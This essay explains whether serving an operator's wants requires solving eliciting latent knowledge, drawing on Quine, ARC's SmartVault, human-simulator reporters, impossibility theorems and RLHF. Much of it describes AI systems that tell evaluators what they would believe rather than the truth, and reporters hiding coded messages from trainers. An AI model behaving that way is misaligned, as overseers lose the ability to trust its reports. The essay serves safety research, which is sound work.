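# Whether serving an operator's wants de dicto requires solving eliciting latent knowledge

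## Wants read de dicto, and two ways of picturing the world

AI alignment is the field that studies how to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. Its researchers disagree about what an aligned system would have to match. One influential answer, from the researcher Paul Christiano, asks only that the AI be trying to do what its operator wants. The operator, H for short, is the person or group whom the AI serves. (Some developers use the word more narrowly: for Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, "operators" are those who build on its programming interface, as distinct from end users.)

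An AI that fits Christiano's description aims at H's wants, whatever they turn out to be. But H frames those wants in H's own concepts, and a capable AI may represent the world in quite different ones, so the AI has to relate the two. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a separate research problem that involves a similar gap. The problem is how to get a trained model to report what it knows, when training may instead have taught it to report what a person would believe after seeing the same evidence. Can an AI serve its operator's wants if nobody has solved ELK?

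### What the definition asks for

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI, A, aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it ..." His analogy is a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to help. The assistant may misread an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it without knowing that H would mind. They may even set out to build a helpful AI and end up building a harmful one. Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned. He uses the word to describe motives, not knowledge or skill, so learning everything about H would make them a better assistant but no more aligned.

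He later settled on the name "intent alignment" for this property and defined it in nearly the same words in an interview with Daniel Filan (2021). His standard example there of an AI without this property is one that wants many paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, sort current uses of "alignment" under three ideals. Under "Task Reliability", a system is misaligned insofar as its outputs fall short of the most competent ones. Under "Social Judiciousness", it is misaligned insofar as it creates or worsens undesirable trends in society, and under "Takeover Avoidance", insofar as it optimises for undesirable effects in the world. Christiano's definition is closest to Takeover Avoidance, since both concern what a system is aiming at. It clearly differs from Task Reliability, because a well-meaning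 but incompetent system can meet Christiano's definition while failing at Task Reliability.

In Christiano's example, an AI, A, thinks its operator, H, likes apples and goes to the store to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano calls this behaviour aligned because A is trying to do what H wants, even though buying apples is not what H wants. He intends his definition of alignment to be read *de dicto*, and A satisfies it on that reading but not on the *de re* one. He grants that someone could defend the *de re* reading, but objects that it brings in many further problems, such as finding out what H likes, which he thinks are less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques.

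Even on the de dicto reading, A is not free to stay ignorant about fruit. H presumably has wants about how A learns H's wants, so an aligned A also has to judge whether to ask. That judgement depends on how much the choice matters to H, how confident A is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. A can also misjudge this and still be aligned.

### Sloops and spies

The Latin phrases mean roughly "about the saying" and "about the thing". Much of the modern discussion goes back to the philosopher W. V. Quine. Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, used the terms "notional" and "relational" for the two readings, and one of his examples is a want. "I want a sloop" may mean that there is a certain sloop, at a certain mooring, that the speaker wants. Or the speaker may be after "mere relief from slooplessness", in which case any sloop will do. Writing ∃x for "there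 is an x such that", the notional reading is

$$\text{I wish that } \exists x\,(x \text{ is a sloop} \wedge \text{I have } x)$$

and the relational reading moves the quantifier outside the wish:

$$\exists x\,(x \text{ is a sloop} \wedge \text{I wish that I have } x)$$

Quine thought the second formula needed repair, and used an example to show why. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat in questionable circumstances, and suspects him of being a spy. Ralph also knows of a grey-haired pillar of the community named Ortcutt, whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach. He does not realise that they are the same man. He believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy, but sincerely denies that Ortcutt is one. Whether Ralph believes the man is a spy therefore depends on how the man is described. Quine called such contexts referentially opaque. He repaired the formula by treating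 relational belief as a relation among a believer, an attribute and an object, so that Ralph believes spyhood *of* Ortcutt, whatever anyone calls him. He added that wishing and striving behave the same way.

"What H wants" is also a description, and an odd one, because A can aim at whatever fits it without knowing what that is. Thomas McKay and Michael Nelson give the nearest parallel in *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010). Sally believes, on purely general grounds, that exactly one person is at Disneyland and that whoever is there is happy. That person is Bill, but it seems wrong to say that Sally has a belief about Bill himself. Brenda, who has been spying on Bill from her hotel room, does have such a belief.

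Put into Quine's notation, Christiano's two readings are

$$\text{de dicto:}\quad A \text{ strives that } \exists x\,(H \text{ wants } x \wedge A \text{ brings } x)$$

$$\text{de re:}\quad \exists x\,(H \text{ wants } x \wedge A \text{ strives that } A \text{ brings } x)$$

In the store, H wants only oranges, and A is not trying to bring oranges, so the de re line is false. The de dicto line still describes A correctly, and A is in Sally's position.

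Philosophers dispute parts of this apparatus. Some let a description be moved out of the belief freely, so that Sally does believe something of Bill after all. On that view A would be trying to get oranges while buying apples, which is hard to accept. Another dispute, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*, is over whether sentences about wanting and seeking report attitudes to propositions at all. Christiano's definition does not depend on how either dispute is settled, because it requires only that an agent can aim at whatever satisfies a description and be mistaken about what satisfies it.

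### A want inside an aim

Christiano's definition puts one attitude, H's want, inside another, A's aim. Both are opaque in Quine's sense. The apples case shows this only for A's aim, but applying Quine's lesson to H shows that the want is opaque too.

Suppose the operator is Ralph, who wants his assistant to watch the man in the brown hat and to leave Ortcutt in peace. The assistant knows, as Ralph does not, that they are the same man. It hasn't made the kind of mistake in the apples example, because it knows what Ralph wants and could recite both wants word for word. But it still has to settle what would count as giving Ralph what he wants in the world as it understands it. Ralph's two wants are tied to different descriptions, but in the assistant's picture of the world both descriptions fit one person, whom it can either watch or leave alone.

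An assistant can therefore go wrong in two ways. In the store, A made a mistake at the outer layer by filling in "what H wants" with the wrong fruit, and learning more about H's tastes would correct it. Ralph's assistant has trouble at the inner layer, where H wants something under H's own description of it, and quoting Ralph further will not help. The inner layer isn't noticeable with oranges, because H and A pick out oranges in the same way. It becomes noticeable when H wants something like "my savings are safe" or "I am still in charge here", and A describes the relevant facts in terms that H does not use.

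The inner layer remains under the de dicto reading, and arguably matters more. An AI that aimed de re at oranges could represent them in whatever way suited its own model. If it aims instead at what H wants, it also takes on H's description, because that description partly determines whether H has got what H wants.

### What "want" might mean

All this leaves the word "want" unexplained, and people use it and related words to mean several things. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, observes that a user's "intention" can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. He warns that if nobody specifies the intention in advance, almost any bad result can later be called "unintended", and a claim of misalignment can't be tested. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that preferences come in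 layers, across time horizons and levels of abstraction, and that interaction partly constructs them. This makes it unclear which layer an AI should treat as authoritative.

Christiano means something quite far from the instruction end of this range. Wei Dai, who debated these ideas with him at length, explains Christiano's usage in *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (2019). IDA is iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's training scheme. Christiano usually uses "preferences" to mean a person's "actual" preferences, rather than those their behaviour reveals or those they would state today. One candidate for these is the preferences the person would arrive at after a long time to think, with help from AI assistants.

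"Short-term" and "on reflection" are independent here, though easy to confuse. A commenter on Wei Dai's list illustrates them with AlphaZero, the chess program. Its long-term preference is to win the game. Its short-term preference is the move its network first proposes. Its short-term preference on reflection is the move it would pick after an enormous search through possible continuations, which is still a preference about the next move. By analogy, H's short-term preference on reflection is what H would want to happen in the near future, given a long time to think about it.

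Christiano treats reflection as a hypothesis about how to capture actual preferences, not as a definition of wanting. He says it could fail because the person who emerges from reflection might be selfish, with values opposed to those of the person who went in. In the 2018 post he calls "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying", a word that nobody knows quite how to apply to an AI. He writes that clarifying the phrase is part of the alignment problem, and that without more clarity nobody will be able to build an AI that tries to do what H wants. He therefore acknowledges that his definition rests on an idealised notion he cannot yet define.

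How much H can check depends on which sense of "want" one picks. If the want is a momentary instruction to buy apples, H can look in the bag. The actual preferences that interest Christiano include wanting to stay in control of one's affairs and wanting to be well informed. He says he doesn't read these as the preferences a user would express on the spot because the user may be unable to tell whether they are in control or well informed. Such a want can be unsatisfied while everything H can see looks fine.

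### Sorting the same house twice

A *world model* is whatever an agent uses to represent how things are and to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. The model's *ontology* is the set of concepts and variables it uses to do this. Two agents can represent the same objects using different concepts and variables without either making an error.

Suppose a daughter and an antiques dealer she has hired are clearing out her dead mother's house. The daughter sorts the contents into things that mattered to her mother and things that merely accumulated. The dealer sorts them by maker, material and date. The daughter's first pile includes a chipped mug but not the good silver, a wedding present nobody liked. No combination of the dealer's categories picks out that pile, and he can value everything in the house correctly without ever forming the idea of things that mattered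 to her mother.

Now the daughter asks him to put aside her mother's engagement ring. Whether a given ring is that ring is a *latent variable*, a quantity that someone infers rather than observes directly. The daughter infers it from an old photograph and from where the ring was lying. The dealer finds a hallmark dated twenty years after the wedding, so this cannot be the engagement ring. The daughter cannot read hallmarks, but a fact the dealer knows in his terms settles the question she cares about in hers.

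John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, points out in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that most of what a human world model contains is latent variables. People sense light and vibration, and from these they infer trees, cars and other people's moods. Wentworth argues that human values mostly concern how these inferred things really are. For example, he wants other people to be happy, rather than just look happy to him. He also notes that someone may care about the happiness of ghosts, in which case the variable in that person's model corresponds to nothing in the world.

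The dealer can tell the daughter that the ring is not her mother's engagement ring, which requires translating a fact about hallmarks into her concepts. Or he can hand it to her without saying so, because she would look at it and say it was the right one. ELK is the problem of getting a trained model to do what the honest dealer does. Such a model would be a *direct translator* of what it knows, rather than a *human simulator* that gives the answer a person would reach from the visible evidence.

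An AI that aims de dicto at what H wants seems to be in the dealer's position whenever H's want depends on a latent variable that H cannot check. The first question is whether it really is in that position and, if so, at which step between wanting and acting the ELK problem arises. This is hard to answer partly because it is unclear whether a bad translation would be an honest mistake, like the apples, or a different aim altogether. Wei Dai has objected that Christiano's definition draws no clear boundary between the two. The second question is how much of ELK such an AI would need. A method that works however training has shaped the model is a lot to ask for, and something much weaker might be enough for most of what people want done.

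## Direct translators and human simulators

The honest dealer and the one who just hands over a ring behave identically whenever the daughter could have checked the ring herself. ELK is hard for the same reason: trainers can reward only answers they can judge, and on those answers a model that reports what it knows may look exactly like one that reports what its trainers would think.

### The SmartVault

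In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain the problem using an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. The SmartVault has a camera and so many moving parts that no person could operate them well, so an AI operates them.

The core of the AI is a *predictor*, a trained neural network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. The AI then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video scores best.

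Most of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. Some keep the diamond on its pedestal, while others let a thief take it and put a screen displaying a picture of it in front of the lens. The video shows a diamond in both cases, and the search scores only videos, so it doesn't favor the plans that protect the diamond. Extra cameras would help for a while, but a more capable system might find ways to fake the footage from all of them. Christiano and his co-authors also dislike the idea of owners continually adding sensors to protect a diamond from their own AI.

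However, something in the predictor must reflect the tampering. The camera will show a diamond because a screen is in the way, and the predictor could hardly predict that image correctly without representing the screen somehow. The proposal is to attach a *reporter*, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. People could ask it whether the diamond is still in the room and reject any plan for which it answers no, without needing to understand how the tampering worked.

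The obvious way to train a reporter is on easy cases, where a weak AI operates the vault and people can see what happened and label the videos. The trainers hope the reporter will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI takes over.

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a graph of variables whose arrows show which depend on which. The human evaluator also has a Bayes net, with different variables. The human's net might contain one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might contain a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Two quite different reporters could then give every label correctly:

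- The *direct translator* goes through the predictor's points, finds the diamond and sets the human's variable to match. It does the same for the human's other variables and answers from the result.
- The *human simulator* takes only the predicted video and the action sequence, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

No one in this discussion has a formal definition of what a network "knows". Christiano and colleagues rely instead on clear cases, in which the question concerns something concrete in the world, the model can predict how people use the relevant words, and some feature of its computation tracks the fact and improves its predictions. A predictor that predicts the video correctly by representing the screen meets these conditions.

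### Two maps between world models

Some notation makes the difference exact. Let H's world model consist of a set of possible histories $S_H$, a prior $P_H$ over them, a set of possible observations $\Omega$, and a function $O_H$ that gives the observation each history would produce. The AI's model has corresponding parts $S_A$, $P_A$, $\Omega$ and $O_A$, and the two models share only $\Omega$. The function Answer takes a question $q$ in H's language and a distribution over H's histories, and returns the answer to $q$ under that distribution.

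A person who sees a video $\omega$ updates on it and answers:

$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q,\omega)=\text{Answer}\big(q,\;P_H(s \mid O_H(s)=\omega)\big)$$

The AI may have more to go on than the video, because it also understands the action sequence. Write $e$ for all its evidence. The answer that H would like to get is

$$\text{IntendedAnswer}(q,e)=\text{Answer}\big(q,\;\tau_{\text{direct}}(P_A(s' \mid e))\big)$$

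where $\tau_{\text{direct}}: S_A \to S_H$ is the intended translation from the AI's histories to H's. (Older notation calls this map $c$.) It may group particles into objects, or sort plants into H's categories. It also discards detail. If the AI represents bacteria and H has only the idea of being sick, the translation keeps the sickness and drops the bacteria.

The human simulator amounts to a different map, $c^*$ in the older notation:

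$$\tau_{\text{simulator}}(s') = P_H\big(s \mid O_H(s)=O_A(s')\big)$$

This map throws away everything about the AI's history $s'$ except the video it would produce, and then asks what H would infer from that video. The two maps agree on an ordinary night and on a clumsy theft, but not on a successful deception:

| History in the AI's model | Camera shows | Direct translation | Simulated human belief |
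|---|---|---|---|
| REAL: diamond present, camera working | diamond | REAL | almost certainly REAL |
| Open theft: diamond gone, camera working | bare pedestal | open theft | open theft |
| FAKE: diamond gone, feed swapped | diamond | FAKE | almost certainly REAL |

H's own model also contains a FAKE history. H understands what it means to swap a camera feed, but cannot tell from the picture that someone has done it.

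Suppose H thinks the diamond is still in the vault on 99 mornings out of 100. When the diamond is there, the screen shows it. When it is gone, the screen shows a diamond only if the thief has replaced the feed with a recording, and H thinks that one thief in ten manages this. H looks at the screen and sees a diamond. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is really there is

$$\frac{0.99\times 1}{0.99\times 1+0.01\times 0.1}=\frac{0.99}{0.991}\approx 99.9\%$$

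Let the AI accept all of H's figures. Both also think that when the diamond is safe, someone swaps the feed anyway, perhaps a technician running a test, on about one night in 50,000. The AI differs from H only in knowing that someone swapped the feed tonight. The recording shows a diamond whether or not there is one, so the picture tells the AI nothing further. Its probability that the diamond is there is

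$$\frac{0.99\times 0.00002}{0.99\times 0.00002+0.01\times 0.1}=\frac{0.0000198}{0.0010198}\approx 2\%$$

A direct translator reports 2% and a human simulator reports 99.9%. H has not reasoned badly, and would also arrive at 2% after learning about the swap. H's confidence is well placed on average, because in 1,000 nights the screen shows a diamond about 991 times and is wrong in only one of them. But that average is over ordinary nights, and a search for plans that leave a diamond on the screen may select cases where the screen is wrong far more often.

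### Why training may favour the simulator

Training adjusts a network to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how far its answers are from the labels. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and get 20 of them wrong. A perfect human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, including the mistakes. A direct translator that answers correctly in every case matches 9,980, so training pushes towards the simulator.

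If the labels contain no mistakes, the two reporters have the same loss, so training needs another way to choose between them. One candidate is to reward simplicity, but which reporter is simpler may depend on the size of the predictor. A simulator has to contain H's whole model of the world and a way of reasoning with it, so its size depends only on H's model. A translator needs only a definition of each of H's concepts in the AI's terms, but those definitions can grow with the AI's model. If the AI describes a room in terms of molecules, then atoms, then fields, each new layer can make it harder to define "how many people are in the room". With a large enough predictor, the simulator may be the simpler of the two, and rewarding simplicity would then favour it over the translator.

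Christiano and colleagues say it is unclear which reporter training would find, and they want a method that does not depend on luck.

Better labels can rule out some human simulators but not all of them. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the video with what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software flaws in the camera. The operator exploits one, while an observer checks three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the label wrong, but one that simulates a tireless observer who checks all hundred flaws gets it right. The second reporter would still miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

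AI assistants could teach people about transistors, which would let them label more cases. Christiano and colleagues reply that this may take far more computation than training the predictor did, because a network can learn to predict something without learning to explain it. Each improvement to the data therefore rules out a less informed simulator, but a better informed one still fits the data.

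### Penalties and their counterexamples

If the labels cannot distinguish the reporters, we may be able to distinguish them by how they work. A *regulariser* is an extra term in the training objective that penalises some feature of a model, such as its size. Researchers at ARC test such proposals on paper as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a possible predictor for which the method would produce a bad reporter.

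In one proposal, the builder penalises reporters for relying on results that come late in the predictor's computation. The predictor computes the diamond's location before it computes the video, so a direct translator can get the location from an early result. A human simulator needs the finished video, which comes last.

The breaker imagines a very competent robber who first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and who will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the theft is still undecided, but the owner will believe the diamond is safe either way. A reporter that answers as soon as it has established either that the diamond is safe or that it will look safe can stop here. The honest reporter has to keep reading, so the penalty favours the dishonest one.

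Another proposal is to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* attributes it to several entrants in a contest the center held in early 2022. The reward is meant to favor direct translators over human simulators. Because the video is the same in the REAL and FAKE histories, a human simulator gives the same answer for both, while a direct translator gives different answers.

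A reporter can satisfy this demand by randomising. It uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed and picks one of the worlds that H would consider possible, with the probability H would give it. In the vault example, it says "gone" for about one internal state in a thousand, regardless of whether the diamond is gone. Its answers vary, but they carry no more information about the diamond than the simulator's do. It is also barely more complicated than the simulator, so a preference for simple or fast reporters will not exclude it.

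The natural repair is to reward *useful* variation. A second AI receives the reporter's answers and must use them for some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Random answers are hard to use for this, but the two AIs could develop a code. The reporter might hide messages in its choice of words or, if the trainers prevent that, in its answers about matters that the video leaves open. An extreme example is what is happening on the dark side of the moon, but these matters also include whether anyone has tampered with the camera, which is what the owner wants to know.

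The Alignment Research Center thought this last counterexample required a substantial extra assumption, because an efficient code of this kind may not exist. It gave prizes to proposals that only such a code could defeat. None of the counterexamples comes from an experiment. They show that a penalty is not guaranteed to work, which is a much weaker result than showing that it would fail on an actual trained network.

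### The limits of feedback

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns part of this argument into theorems. It uses *causal influence diagrams*, graphs that contain chance variables, an agent's decisions and the reward it receives. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when making it. One diagram, $\mathcal{M}^*$, describes the actual environment, and another, $\mathcal{M}^A$, describes the environment as the agent believes it to be.

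Suppose someone asks the agent about a variable $Y$ when it has observed $o$. The answer $y$ is *honest* if no other value seems likelier to the agent:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=y \mid o)\;\ge\;\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=\hat y \mid o)\quad\text{for every value } \hat y$$

An answer is *truthful* if $Y$ has that value. A football referee who trusts a linesman with a 99% record will sometimes make an honest call that is false. In the vault, an AI that gives the diamond a 2% chance of being there must answer "no" to be honest. An AI that gives it a 51% chance must answer "yes", though an owner might find the probability more helpful. Friedl and colleagues define honesty for assertions without probabilities because language models mostly answer that way.

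Under this definition, correct feedback makes honesty the agent's best policy, because an agent rewarded for each true answer expects the most reward from saying what it thinks is most likely. The theorem on when honesty and truth coincide also requires that the agent's observations settle the value of $Y$, so that a perfect reasoner would be certain of it, and that the agent's capability pass a certain threshold. The theorem covers only diagrams with one decision and one reward, where the best policy depends on what the world is like and the answer affects nothing else that bears on the reward.

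In practice, the feedback comes from an evaluator who cannot observe everything and rewards answers that match their own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally on the training cases gives dishonest answers. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator, a generalisation of the human simulator. Random mistakes need not have this effect, so the 20 bad labels in 10,000 may do no harm if they are random, but they matter if they all come from the same overlooked trick.

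The impossibility theorem deals with an evaluator who makes no mistakes at all in training. It has four conditions:

1. The reward is for matching the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator is never mistaken on the training distributions.
3. The evaluator is mistaken on at least one distribution outside them.
4. The training method is indifferent between agents that perform optimally on the training distributions, which means that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

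Under these conditions the method *may* produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares two goals: saying what is most likely true and saying what the evaluator will say. Both goals lead to the same answers on the training distributions, so an agent that pursues the evaluator's approval everywhere is optimal in training, and an indifferent method might return it. On the distribution where the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the evaluator's answer.

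The theorem is weaker than the title suggests. It gives no probability that the simulator will appear, and its fourth condition requires the method to be indifferent between the translator and the simulator. A method that looks inside the network, or that favours some kinds of network over others, need not be indifferent. The regularisers were meant to remove this indifference.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers use the same variables, so their result does not depend on the two having different concepts. An AI that shared H's ontology completely could still learn to say what H would think. They point out that when the ontologies do differ, and a question is about something that matches nothing in the AI's model, it may be unclear what an honest answer would be.

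### LawZero's honest predictor

One attempt to avoid indifference starts with the training data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the "Scientist AI" of LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded by the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. Scientist AI is a predictor that assigns probabilities to statements in natural language. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad prior and the data.

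Before training, a processing step rewrites measurements and proved theorems as plain statements of fact, and nearly everything else as a record that somebody said something. For example, "X" becomes "author A wrote X", which is true even if X is false. The predictor then has to explain why A wrote X, and the design includes "X is true" among the possible explanations. The predictor therefore has to assign a probability to X itself, although nobody has labelled X.

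Users ask about the facts. In the vault example, they would ask for the probability that the diamond is in the room, and hope to hear 2%. If they asked instead for the probability that a guard who had watched the video would *say* it was there, the answer should be close to 99.9%.

This works only if "the diamond is in the room" keeps its ordinary meaning inside the predictor. Bengio and colleagues expect it to, because a single fact can explain what many sources say more compactly than imitating each source would, but they say this premise still needs validation. It seems plausible for ordinary thefts, which leave other traces, such as a diamond that turns up for sale, but less secure for a deception that leaves no trace in the data, since "X is true" and "anyone would conclude X" then explain the same records equally well. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*,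 Bengio (2025) acknowledged that he could not completely rule out that the meaning of such variables would drift, and suggested testing for it.

In the same talk he offered a limited guarantee, treating the predictor as sorting statements into true, false and unknown. He argued that with enough data and computation its confident answers become trustworthy, although it may still label a statement unknown when it has latent knowledge of the answer. He considers this enough for safety because a cautious operator can block any action unless the predictor is confident that the risk of harm is low.

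The 2026 paper also concedes that ELK is not fully resolved, since a network might hold beliefs that it cannot put into words. It argues that safety does not require a full solution. To be dangerous, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and training never rewards it for what its answers bring about. The paper proves a bound of the form

$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor})\;\le\; C\times R$$

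where $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. Bengio illustrates why $R$ should be tiny with the game of Go. If one move in a hundred is good enough and a win takes a hundred moves, random play wins with probability $0.01^{100}$, or $10^{-200}$.

A human simulator does not fit this picture well. Its single rule, "say what a person would conclude", produces false reassurance wherever appearances mislead people, so it doesn't need a hundred lucky choices. Asking how common such predictors are at a given level of loss restates the original ELK question. LawZero would presumably answer that the factual form of the data gives simulators a higher loss. If so, the safety argument depends on the same premise about meaning as the honesty argument. That premise is hard to assess because the paper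 specifies what the rewriting step must achieve but does not yet supply a finished algorithm for it.

### Reporters of neither kind

Training might also produce reporters that are neither direct translators nor human simulators. Logicians distinguish a set of sentences from an *interpretation* of them, which assigns each word to something in a chosen domain. The same sentences can be true under many interpretations. A reporter is like an interpretation whose domain is the predictor's network, and training selects one that makes the teacher's answers true. Unlike a human speaker, the network gives no feedback when it is translated badly.

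Suppose the predictor represents the weight on the pedestal. A reporter could interpret "the diamond is there" as "the pedestal is carrying forty grams", and if no training case separates the two, its answers will match every label. This reporter is not a human simulator, because it correctly answers "no" when a thief leaves the pedestal bare and fakes the camera feed. It isn't a direct translator either, because it answers "yes" when the diamond has been replaced with a glass copy of the same weight, even if a person could spot the copy on camera.

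More data would eliminate this reporter, but not every reporter of this kind. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation, and logicians know how to construct one. In principle, a reporter could work out what the teacher would say and then build an interpretation of the network that makes those answers true. It would behave like a human simulator, yet each answer would formally count as a correct translation. A reporter could also faithfully read off the predictor's own representation of what the teacher believes.

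On this view, asking for an honest translation is not enough, because the trainers need the *intended* one, and labels alone do not determine which that is. One suggestion is to train reporters on the judgements of researchers who study networks' internals, and to follow each concept from the point in training where it first appears. Such a reporter would inherit those researchers' mistakes, but its training would at least encourage it to use information about how the network is organised.

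The objection is good, but it weakens the two-way contrast more than it weakens the case for worrying about ELK. The contrast was only an illustration, and extra bad candidates make the intended reporter harder to find. The impossibility theorem is unaffected because it requires only one bad candidate. Real networks may well be mixtures, and the Alignment Research Center expects a model trained to compress a predictor's state to translate in some places and imitate people in others.

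### Two scales for a solution

A claim to have solved ELK could mean several things, depending on which questions the solution covers and which AIs it works for.

*Narrow* ELK covers questions that already mean something to H and have a clear answer for anyone who understands the situation. Christiano and colleagues use examples to explore the boundary. Suppose Bob names Paris as the capital of France, but the answer came from a tiny machine that has replaced part of his brain. A narrow reporter must not say that he gave this answer because he learned it at school. If tiny machines nudge Bob's neurons as he picks the number 7 at random, the reporter may simply say that the choice was random, because H has no more detailed explanation for the machines to contradict. But if someone has replaced a chair with an identical one, the reporter must not say that the chair looks the same because nothing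 has happened to it.

*Ambitious* ELK also covers borderline cases and ideas that H does not yet have, such as whether some alien form of life matters morally. H cannot always tell whether a question is narrow or ambitious. For example, someone in 1763 who asked whether a lump of jade was still in the vault would have thought the question clear. Chemists later found that "jade" covers two different minerals, and an AI that knew this might foresee one turning into the other. Christiano and colleagues aim only for the narrow version, which they think has a good chance of being enough to deploy powerful AI safely.

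*Worst-case* ELK requires a training method that works however training shapes the network, with little extra computation. In 2021 Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that such a method exists. A more modest aim is a method that works on the networks people actually build, which experiments on language models can test directly. ARC's counterexamples count against a proposal only as a worst-case solution. Likewise, the theorem of Friedl and colleagues rules out certainty, but a method could still succeed on every network anyone trains.

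Progress on one scale does not bring progress on the other. A method that answered only "is the diamond in the room?" but worked for any possible predictor would be very narrow and still count as a worst-case solution. A reporter that explained new physics honestly for this year's models might fail on next year's. Christiano and colleagues concentrate on the worst case because they fear that a method that works on AIs of roughly human ability could stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another.

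## Why acting on an operator's wants needs a translation

A reporter has to put what an AI knows into its operator's concepts. An AI that answers no questions and simply acts seems to face a similar task, because it has to judge whether the outcome it is about to bring about is the one H wants. Serving a want takes three steps:

1. Find H in the AI's world model.
2. Work out what H wants, in H's terms.
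3. Decide which states of the AI's world model would satisfy that want.

Finding H already involves some translation, because "the operator" might mean a person, an account or whoever is at the keyboard. These differ when a colleague borrows H's laptop. But designers can test which meaning the AI uses in ordinary ways, such as putting someone else at the keyboard and watching whose instructions it follows.

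Working out what H wants is harder, and an AI might learn only what H would say on the subject. Suppose for now that it learns exactly what H wants, which is for the diamond to be in the vault and not just on the screen. It still has to decide which arrangements of its own variables count as the diamond being in the vault. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, discusses designers who want to hand-code a goal about diamonds and who might know precisely what diamonds are but not how to find them in the agent's model of its environment. ARC describes the core difficulty of ELK in much the same way, as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

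### Jenner's type argument

The alignment researcher Erik Jenner has put the case for such a map in terms of types. A function's type is the kind of input it takes and the kind of output it gives. If H's wants are a utility function, which assigns a number to each state according to how much H wants it, then that function takes states in H's ontology:

$$U_{\text{human}}: S_H \to \mathbb{R}$$

The AI predicts the results of its actions as states in its own ontology, so to compare them it needs a function of a different type:

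$$U_{\text{AI}}: S_A \to \mathbb{R}$$

Feeding one of the AI's states into $U_{\text{human}}$ is like looking up an engine number in a phone book. Something has to convert the AI's states into H's first. With a map $\tau: S_A \to S_H$, the AI can use

$$U_{\text{AI}} = U_{\text{human}} \circ \tau$$

where the circle means "apply τ, then $U_{\text{human}}$". The AI takes a predicted outcome, finds the state in H's ontology that it corresponds to, and looks up how much H wants that. If τ returns probabilities over several of H's states, as the human simulator does, the AI takes the average of their values. The argument also works if H's wants only rank states without putting numbers on them, because a ranking too is defined over H's states.

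An AI that avoided the conversion by planning in H's ontology would inherit H's blind spots. If the antiques dealer had used only the daughter's categories, he couldn't have used hallmarks to identify the ring, and he would have handed her the wrong one without knowing it. Wentworth describes this dilemma in *The Pointers Problem*. An AI that uses the human's model may predict badly, but a better model may contain nothing that the human's values apply to.

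However, the equation is a weak constraint. If every value of $U_{\text{AI}}$ is also a value of $U_{\text{human}}$, some τ satisfies the equation, because τ can map each of the AI's states to any human state with the same number. An AI with a terrible goal can therefore count as serving H's wants under a terrible translation. So it matters which τ an AI's behaviour fits, whether or not anyone has written that τ down.

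### The translation that ratings supply

Developers often train AI systems with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare examples of an AI's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the AI learns to act in ways that the reward model scores highly. If people judge videos, the reward model maps each video directly to a number, without any translation.

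Jenner points out that this procedure still contains a τ. People score a video based on what they think is happening in it, so the reward model behaves like H's true utility function applied to H's interpretation of the video. This makes τ the human simulator, although no one chose it.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a paper that Jenner co-wrote, proved a version of this claim. In their model, $G(s)$ is the true value of a history $s$, and $B(s \mid o)$ is the probability that H gives to that history after seeing observation $o$. H compares observations by their expected value under these beliefs, with some random noise, while the training method assumes that H has seen everything. If each history produces exactly one observation $O(s)$, then with unlimited comparisons the method learns

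$$G_{\text{obs}}(s') = \sum_{s} B\big(s \mid O(s')\big)\,G(s)$$

up to an added constant. This is the value of what H believes has happened, or $U_{\text{human}} \circ \tau_{\text{simulator}}$ in the notation used here. The AI then learns whatever policy looks best to H.

In this proof, H and the AI describe the world with the same set of states. The right translation would leave every state unchanged, but training still finds the simulator.

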